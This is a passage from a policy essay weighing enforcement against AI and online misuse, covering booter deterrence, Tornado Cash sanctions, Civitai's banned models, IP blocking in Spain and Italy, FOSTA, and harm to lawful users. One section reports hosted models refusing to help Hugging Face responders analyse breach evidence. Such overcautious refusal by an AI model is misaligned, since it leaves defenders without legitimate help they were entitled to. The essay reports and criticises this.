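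Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the British result may be partly due to police visits. During the same period, officers were visiting suspected booter users at home and inviting some to workshops. This explanation fits Nagin's findings, because a visit shows someone that the police know who they are, which an advertisement cannot do. The advertisements also reached few people at first. In January 2018 they appeared about 12,700 times and drew 517 clicks, although people can read an advertisement without clicking on it.

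The later study could also have missed a modest effect. It sorted attacks by the victim's country, but the advertisements were shown to potential attackers. In one booter's records, only 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If the advertisements stopped 20% of those domestic attacks, total attacks on Dutch targets would fall by only about 10%, too little for the study to detect. The campaigns may have helped somewhat, but the evidence is weak.

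Collier and colleagues think young users believed that booters were more or less legal, and that the British advertisements corrected this belief before newcomers got involved. They doubt that the advertisements worked by making people afraid of arrest. If they are right, similar messages might discourage first-time users of nudify apps that present themselves as ordinary photo editors.

### Deterrence that nobody can see

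A person who decides not to commit a crime leaves no record. Nagin points out that the share of reported crimes that lead to an arrest is therefore a misleading measure of the risk of being caught. A shop with a police officer at the door may have no robberies and so no arrests, although anyone who robbed it would almost certainly be caught. Few prosecutions for misusing an AI model could likewise mean that the law deters misuse or that nobody enforces it.

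Displacement can look like deterrence to researchers who watch only one site. Collier and colleagues cite a study of vDOS, a large booter whose customers could no longer pay through PayPal. Only 11% switched to Bitcoin. The other 89% may have given up or moved to a booter that still accepted PayPal.

Displacement is easier to check for on city streets than online. When police increase patrols in high-crime places, researchers can also count crimes nearby. Nagin reports that such studies found no material increase in crime in surrounding areas, and some found a decrease. A website's users can go to any other site that offers the same thing, so researchers have no equivalent surrounding area to check.

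Counting attacks across the whole internet avoids part of this problem, but attackers can also change their methods. After the FBI's seizures in December 2018, the decoy computers that Collier and colleagues relied on recorded little new growth, but from March 2019 the booters' own counters kept rising. The researchers think booters had moved to a type of attack the decoys could not detect.

Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use an open-weight model. Surveys could help estimate use, although people may not admit to a crime.

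### Determined offenders

Experience tends to make offenders less afraid of punishment. Exploring the Problem Space (2022), a website, quotes an earlier review in which Nagin found that novices think punishment is more likely than experienced offenders do. People who have escaped arrest also worry less about it. Someone who has run a stripped model at home for a year without trouble has good reason to think the risk is low.

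Several studies suggest that threats have little effect on this group. Moneva and Leukfeldt summarise experiments in which computer intruders saw a warning banner. The banners did not reduce the number of first or repeat intrusions, though some seemed to make intrusions shorter. Critics note that the researchers could not tell whether the intruders were people or automated programs. Collier and colleagues cite research in which dark-web drug sales appeared to rise after a widely reported court sentence. Many cryptocurrency thieves also kept using Tornado Cash while it was under sanctions.

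The evidence on active offenders is fairly consistent but weaker than the evidence on casual users. These studies leave out anyone a penalty has already deterred, so they probably understate how well deterrence works. Still, none of this evidence suggests that longer sentences or more warnings would stop a committed group from misusing a model it already has.

### Developers and operators

Kerr's view that businesses are easier to regulate than individuals also fits people who run a service openly. Hack Forums closed its booter section after its owner spoke by phone with an FBI agent, and a 13-week fall in attacks followed. The companies that dropped Tornado Cash users responded similarly, before any court had ruled against them. These are only individual cases, though.

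Fear of arrest can also lead a developer to release something dangerous. Three weeks after police arrested two booter operators in September 2016, the developer of Mirai, the program behind a huge botnet, published its source code on Hack Forums. Collier and colleagues write that the developer apparently feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy, since anyone could have one once the code was public. Three weeks after that, a Mirai botnet attacked a company that provided basic internet services, and Twitter, PayPal and Netflix went offline for many users. A developer who expects a raid could publish a model's weights for the same reason, and nobody could recall them afterwards.

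Claims that enforcement deters ordinary software developers rest largely on advocacy. After GitHub removed the Tornado Cash code and suspended its contributors, the digital-rights group EFF warned that government action could discourage people from publishing such code. It represented Matthew Green, a computer science professor who wanted to keep the code available. Lawfare published a commentary arguing that contributors to other privacy tools now feared punishment for what strangers did with their work. These accounts make the fear plausible but do not measure how many developers stopped work, moved abroad or closed a project.

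The closest large dataset concerns sanctions, a different kind of pressure. Because of sanctions, GitHub restricted some services for users in certain places in 2019, then lifted the restrictions for some of those users, including Iranians, in 2021. Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities*, examined about 156,000 user profiles from 2008 to 2022. Many targeted developers found ways to keep working during the restrictions, and developers returned to the site when GitHub lifted them.

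Those developers were inconvenienced because of where they lived, not threatened with prison for what they had built, as the mixer's developers were. The study therefore suggests that losing access to a service does not end open-source work, but it offers little evidence on whether fear of prosecution does. A better test would compare contributions to privacy software with contributions to similar but legally safer projects, before and after the arrest of one mixer developer in August 2022 and the charges against two others a year later.

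The evidence on AI developers is no stronger. Moonshot published Kimi K3 despite threats of sanctions, but one company's decision cannot show how others would respond.

### Uploaders of banned models

After Civitai banned models of real people, users copied about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Researchers found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models, according to 404 Media, so the copies are at most about a tenth of the total. The earlier count of 34,000 implied a share of about 15%.

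The people who moved the models also relabelled them. On Hugging Face they used names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so moderators and casual visitors would not find the files by searching for a celebrity's name. They then built a separate website where anyone who knew about it could enter a model's old name, link or checksum and get the new address. Someone also shared a program that copied models from Civitai in batches.

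Transformer found that a few accounts appear to have uploaded much of this material, and that Hugging Face had not banned the accounts Transformer reviewed. Most of the original uploaders may therefore have done nothing to save their models. It is unknown whether they stopped making new ones. They also risked little more than losing a file or an account, so the episode is evidence of how they responded to a site's rules, not to the threat of prosecution.

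Because so few people did most of the copying, identifying and prosecuting them might reduce the supply more than warning thousands of ordinary users.

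## Harm to lawful users and bystanders

Prosecuting the few people who copied most of Civitai's banned models would affect no one else. Most other enforcement measures also affect people who share a blacklist, an internet address, a payment account or a website with the target, many of whom have done nothing unlawful. Some recovered within hours, while others waited years or had to repair the damage themselves.

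### Money that nobody asked for

Nobody can refuse an incoming payment on Ethereum. In the first 48 hours of the Tornado Cash sanctions, unknown people sent withdrawals of 0.1 ether from the mixer to addresses whose owners had not asked for them. Liu and colleagues found that 12 ether, or roughly 120 payments, reached addresses holding more than 9 million ether. The recipients included the Ethereum Foundation, several large exchanges and ordinary users of financial apps.

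The trick worked against services that used a yes-or-no blacklist, which checks only whether an account has received anything from a sanctioned source and so treats a tenth of an ether the same as a thousand. Liu and colleagues report that the payments disrupted the website of Aave, a lending service. The 9 million figure measures exposure, not loss, because much of that ether probably belonged to exchanges, which few services would turn away. Ordinary users whom a website refused still had their money but had to find another way to use it.

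Liu and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no answer with a proportion:

taint score = ether traceable to sanctioned addresses ÷ all the ether in the account

When the account pays someone, the payment carries the same proportion of tainted ether with it. The researchers first tried a threshold of 5%. In four invented cases, a service that refused accounts at or above that score would decide as follows:

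| Account | Clean ether | Ether from the mixer | Yes-or-no blacklist | Taint score | Decision at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large saver, sent money unasked | 100 | 0.1 | Refuse | 0.1% | Accept |
| Small saver, sent money unasked | 1 | 0.1 | Refuse | 9.1% | Refuse |
| Thief with a new account | 0 | 100 | Refuse | 100% | Refuse |
| Thief with plenty of clean money | 2,000 | 100 | Refuse | 4.8% | Accept |

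The score protects large savers but not small ones, and a rich thief can mix stolen money with enough other money to pass. A service could protect small savers by ignoring very small sums, but thieves might then split their money into such sums.

When the sanctions ended in March 2025, about 67.9 million addresses held some ether that could have come from the mixer. A yes-or-no rule that followed every payment onwards would have flagged them all, while the 5% threshold flags about 623,000. The threshold spares bystanders, but the addresses below it held 76% of the traceable ether, partly because exchanges pool their customers' money. The method does better on a single fresh theft. In a test on money stolen from the exchange Bybit, about 98% of the accounts it flagged were on public lists of the thief's addresses, and it found 74% of the listed accounts.

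The sanctions harmed law-abiding depositors more than the thieves who ignored them. People with lawful deposits in the mixer could still withdraw them, and many did so immediately. There were more withdrawals on the first day of the sanctions than on any later day while they were in force. But Americans who obeyed the sanctions had to leave their deposits in the mixer or ask the Treasury for permission to withdraw them, and the sanctions lasted 957 days. People with USDC in the mixer couldn't withdraw it, whatever their nationality, because the issuer had frozen the pool.

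### Websites that share an address

An internet provider can block a website by its name or by its IP address, the number of the machine that serves it. Blocking by address risks blocking other websites too, because websites share addresses. Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues found in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* that fewer than 0.2% of website names have an ordinary (IPv4) address to themselves, and that some addresses serve millions of names.

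In December 2024 a Barcelona court ordered Spanish internet providers to block IP addresses linked to pirate football streams during matches. OONI, a non-profit that tracks internet censorship with the help of volunteers, measured the effect from January to June 2026 in *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*. Of the 9.2 million website names it tested, 554,507 were affected at some point. Blocking only 4 to 20 addresses in a given hour often disrupted more than 400,000 sites, most of which used Cloudflare.

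That count overstates the harm in some ways. It includes the pirate sites themselves and sites that may have stayed partly reachable. Some of the other sites, such as the Australian Senate's, have few visitors in Spain on a Saturday night. Cloudflare helped pay for the research, and LaLiga, the football league behind the blocks, disputes its methods (Van der Sar, *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*). But the count probably also misses some blocks, because OONI had data only for the addresses its volunteers happened to test.

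The blocks usually end soon after each match ends, but on the network of Telefónica, which broadcasts the matches and helped to obtain the order, OONI recorded 144 separate hours with more than 400,000 sites affected. That is six full days in about five months. *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante* (Bustos, 2026) reports that a consultant in the small town of Pego had lost 115 hours of access to his own business by October. Xataka On quotes an online seller asking who would pay for a day's lost sales, and another user describing a pupil who could not open digital textbooks for three weekends in a row. *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order* (Van der Sar) reports that in November the blocks also hit the customer support forum of Movistar, Telefónica's own internet service.

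Spanish courts have given these people little help. The Barcelona court refused to annul its order, and on 27 November 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to hear an appeal by RootedCON, a security association, without ruling on whether the blocks were lawful. ADSLZone's *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026) reports that the court also declined to hear Cloudflare's appeal. Camiña's *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?* (2026) reports LaLiga's claim that piracy costs up to €700 million a year. Even if that figure is right, it does not measure how much the blocks save.

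Italy's system affects fewer sites for much longer. Under Piracy Shield, copyright owners report an address or a website name, and internet providers must block it within 30 minutes. Nobody checks the report first. The regulator keeps the list secret, but Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, in *90th Minute*, found a leaked copy and confirmed that it was genuine. In June 2025 they identified 510 working websites that had nothing to do with streaming but were partly or wholly blocked, including those of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery. Another 665 had been affected earlier but had apparently escaped by moving, because their old addresses were still on the list. Sites caught by mistake stayed affected for about 320 days on average.

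Both figures are low estimates, since the researchers could classify only sites that still responded. Single mistakes have also briefly done far more damage. In February 2024, blocking one Cloudflare IP address made more than 40,000 sites unreachable from Italy.

Since October 2024, owners have been able to ask the regulator to lift a block, but only within five days, as Sommese explained in a talk. Someone who can't see the list may not discover the block in time. A Portuguese hosting company noticed only that its email to Italian customers had stopped, and it asked for a new address without learning why the old one had failed. Sommese and colleagues also found 451 blocked addresses that their owners had since leased to somebody else, so the new customers received addresses that didn't work in Italy. Meanwhile, of the blocked pirate website names that the researchers could follow, about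 60% later pointed to at least one address that wasn't on the list.

Blocking by name is much more precise and accounted for only two of the 510 innocent sites. An enforcer who wants to block a nudify site should therefore use its name, especially as more than half of these sites share Cloudflare's addresses with other businesses. However, blocking by name can't single out one harmful model on a repository. Every model on Hugging Face is under the same website name, so an internet provider would have to block more than 3 million models to block one, and only Hugging Face can remove the individual file.

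### Buyers who lost their card payments

When a card company drops a merchant, it also cuts off every lawful customer who pays that merchant by card. Civitai lost its card processor in May 2025, and the loss affected people who generated landscapes as much as those who generated sexual images.

Restoring the usual payment method took about five months and covered only the separate site without sexual content. People who made lawful sexual images of fictional adults still had to pay by other means. The payment company could not distinguish a landscape from a fake nude of a real person, as a filter on the image generator could have done.

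### A liability law and sex workers

In 2018 the US Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). It penalized websites that promote or facilitate prostitution and removed part of their protection from liability for users' posts. It therefore threatened sites where adults advertised sex work by choice as well as sites that traffickers used.

GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a review by Congress's audit office, found that prosecutors had brought only one case under FOSTA in three years, because the law was new and older laws had worked well. Reason (2021) notes that five of the six federal prosecutions of commercial sex platforms since the law passed did not include FOSTA charges. Fight for the Future's *New GAO Report confirms* (2021), a statement by a group that opposes the law, quotes the audit office as finding that no court had awarded civil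 damages under the law and nobody had sought criminal restitution.

Websites reacted anyway, and much of the harm fell on sex workers. Brookings summarises studies suggesting that the law probably put them at greater risk, because people who lost the sites where they advertised and communicated had to work on the street. It is hard to say how much of this FOSTA caused. In April 2018, the month it became law, federal authorities also seized Backpage, the largest site for buying and selling sex, without relying on FOSTA. A study that compares sex workers' lives before and after that month mostly measures the combined effect of the two events.

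The changes may have harmed trafficking victims too. The New Republic quotes the audit office's finding that evidence had become harder to gather as platforms moved overseas and adopted complex payment systems. A site abroad may ignore a subpoena about a missing person that a site in the United States could answer.

Broad liability for hosting AI models could have similar results. A repository that might have to pay damages for any harmful image could delete every model that can generate nudity, because checking each one would cost more than losing the users. This harm is also the hardest to reverse. Congress could repeal a liability law, but the websites might not return, and repeal would not undo an assault on somebody who had lost a safer way to find clients.

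### Defenders whose requests look like attacks

When Hugging Face's security staff investigated the July 2026 break-in, leading hosted models refused to analyse the evidence. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, identifies Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable as two of these models. Hugging Face said the models' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

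The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that ran on the company's own machines, so the records, which contained passwords, never left the company. The model helped them reconstruct the attack, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

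This is only one incident, and Hugging Face has reason to publicise the lesson because its business depends on open models. Not every company could apply the lesson, either. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), and running a model of that size at a useful speed takes expensive data-centre hardware. A small firm without that hardware would have to rent a server and send its records there.

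Developers could vet defenders and give those they approve a model with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic did for its partners with Claude Mythos 5. In principle, this would have met Hugging Face's need without giving attackers the same tool. But a company under attack can't wait for approval, so it would have to apply in advance, and many small companies wouldn't think to do so. Approved users can also lose access. The export order of June 2026 cut off even the approved users of Mythos 5, and the first to regain access waited two weeks.

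Vetted access could still cover many defenders if approval were quick and the models ran on the defenders' own machines. But a developer that hands over weights has to trust every recipient not to leak them. For now, the best arrangement is hosted access for most defenders and an open model for those who can't send their data elsewhere. A ban on open models would take them away from law-abiding companies, while attackers would keep the copies they already have.

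### Researchers and poorer countries

Supporters of open models often argue that researchers and people in poorer countries would lose most from restrictions. The argument is plausible, because a free model costs nothing to license and anyone with a copy can study or adapt every part of it, but the evidence is thin. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, acknowledge that few studies directly measure the benefits of advanced open-weight models. They cite figures from GitHub, the code-sharing site, which counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2023. The number of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America also rose sharply.

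GitHub links this growth to open AI tools only indirectly, and more people in those regions might have joined the site anyway. Some of the projects probably used hosted models too. A better study would compare research groups that could afford hosted models with groups that could not, before and after a capable open model appeared.

Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* suggests a compromise in which developers would assess each model, publish the safer ones, and give the riskiest, such as a model that could help design biological weapons, only to vetted researchers. Özcan and colleagues also propose tying openness to demonstrated safety. This would spare most researchers, because most models would remain open. But vetters will find a well-known American university easier to approve than a small laboratory in Nairobi. In June, the first organisations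 to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American.

### The people harmed when nobody enforces

Lax enforcement also harms bystanders. A woman whose classmate makes a fake nude of her never chose to use an AI model, and she can't take the picture back once it has spread. Nudify sites have tens of millions of visitors a month, so even if a small share of visits produced a picture of a real person, the number of victims would be very large. By contrast, a lawful user who loses a free photo editor because of enforcement can usually switch to another.

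This difference justifies accepting some loss to lawful users, but it doesn't justify every measure. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people use an image-editing service, and 1,000 of them use it to undress people in photographs. Closing the service stops all 1,000 abusers but takes the editor away from 99,000 lawful users. A filter that catches 90% of the abusers and wrongly refuses 1% of the lawful users stops 900 abusers and inconveniences 990 lawful users.

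| Measure | Abusers stopped | Lawful users affected | Lawful users affected per abuser stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 900 | 990 | 1.1 |
| Closing the service | 1,000 | 99,000 | 99 |
| Extra effect of closing it | 100 | 98,010 | 980 |

Closing the service affects 980 more lawful users for each additional abuser it stops. That could still be worthwhile if the abuse is serious enough and the lawful users have other editors. But some of the 1,000 abusers would also switch to another editor, which would raise the number of lawful users affected per abuser stopped. If the service refuses to install a filter, closure is the only option left, and the case for it is strong.

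Victims are also worse off when a measure hurts bystanders without helping anyone. FOSTA's supporters could point to the terrible harm that traffickers do, but in its first three years the law led to one prosecution and no damages. The seriousness of a crime makes an effective measure more valuable, but it isn't evidence that a particular measure works.

### How well each lever can be aimed and reversed

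| Lever | How precisely an enforcer can aim it | How people can get back what they lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on software | Poorly: they affect all users, and a yes-or-no blacklist also catches people sent money unasked | The government lifts the sanctions, which took 957 days for Tornado Cash |
| Blocking by IP address | Poorly: thousands of sites may share one address | In Spain, mostly by waiting for the match to end; in Italy, often only by moving |
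| Blocking by website name | Well for a site with one purpose, badly for a repository | The enforcer deletes the name from the list |
| Refusing card payments | Poorly: the refusal covers the merchant's whole business | The merchant finds a new processor, usually on stricter terms |
| Removal or refusal by a host | Well: a host can delete one file, and an inference provider can refuse one request | The host restores the file or adjusts the filter |
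| Liability | Poorly if the law is broad, because companies drop lawful material to be safe | A court or legislature changes the rule, and companies decide whether to return |

Hosts rank best on both measures, although a careless host can still delete lawful files. The table shows what is technically possible, which may differ from what enforcers do. For example, removing a name from a blocklist takes seconds, but the name stays there until someone decides to remove it.

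In May 2026 a Paris court ordered DNS services, which look up the addresses of websites, to block six domain names used to stream pirated tennis. Van der Sar's *Inside a French Piracy Blocklist* reports that by November the list had grown to 118 names and nobody had removed any. It still included a site that the US government had seized months earlier and two names that now belong to TorrentFreak, the news site that published the article. After the court threatened it with daily penalties, the DNS service Quad9 announced that it would stop serving France, so its French users will lose a service they were using lawfully.

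The Spanish blocks are poorly targeted, but most of them expire automatically. When a block has an expiry date, the enforcer, who knows about the block and benefits from it, has to renew it to keep it in place. Otherwise the block stays until someone it harms, such as a mechanic or an accountant, gets it lifted, and that person may not know it exists.
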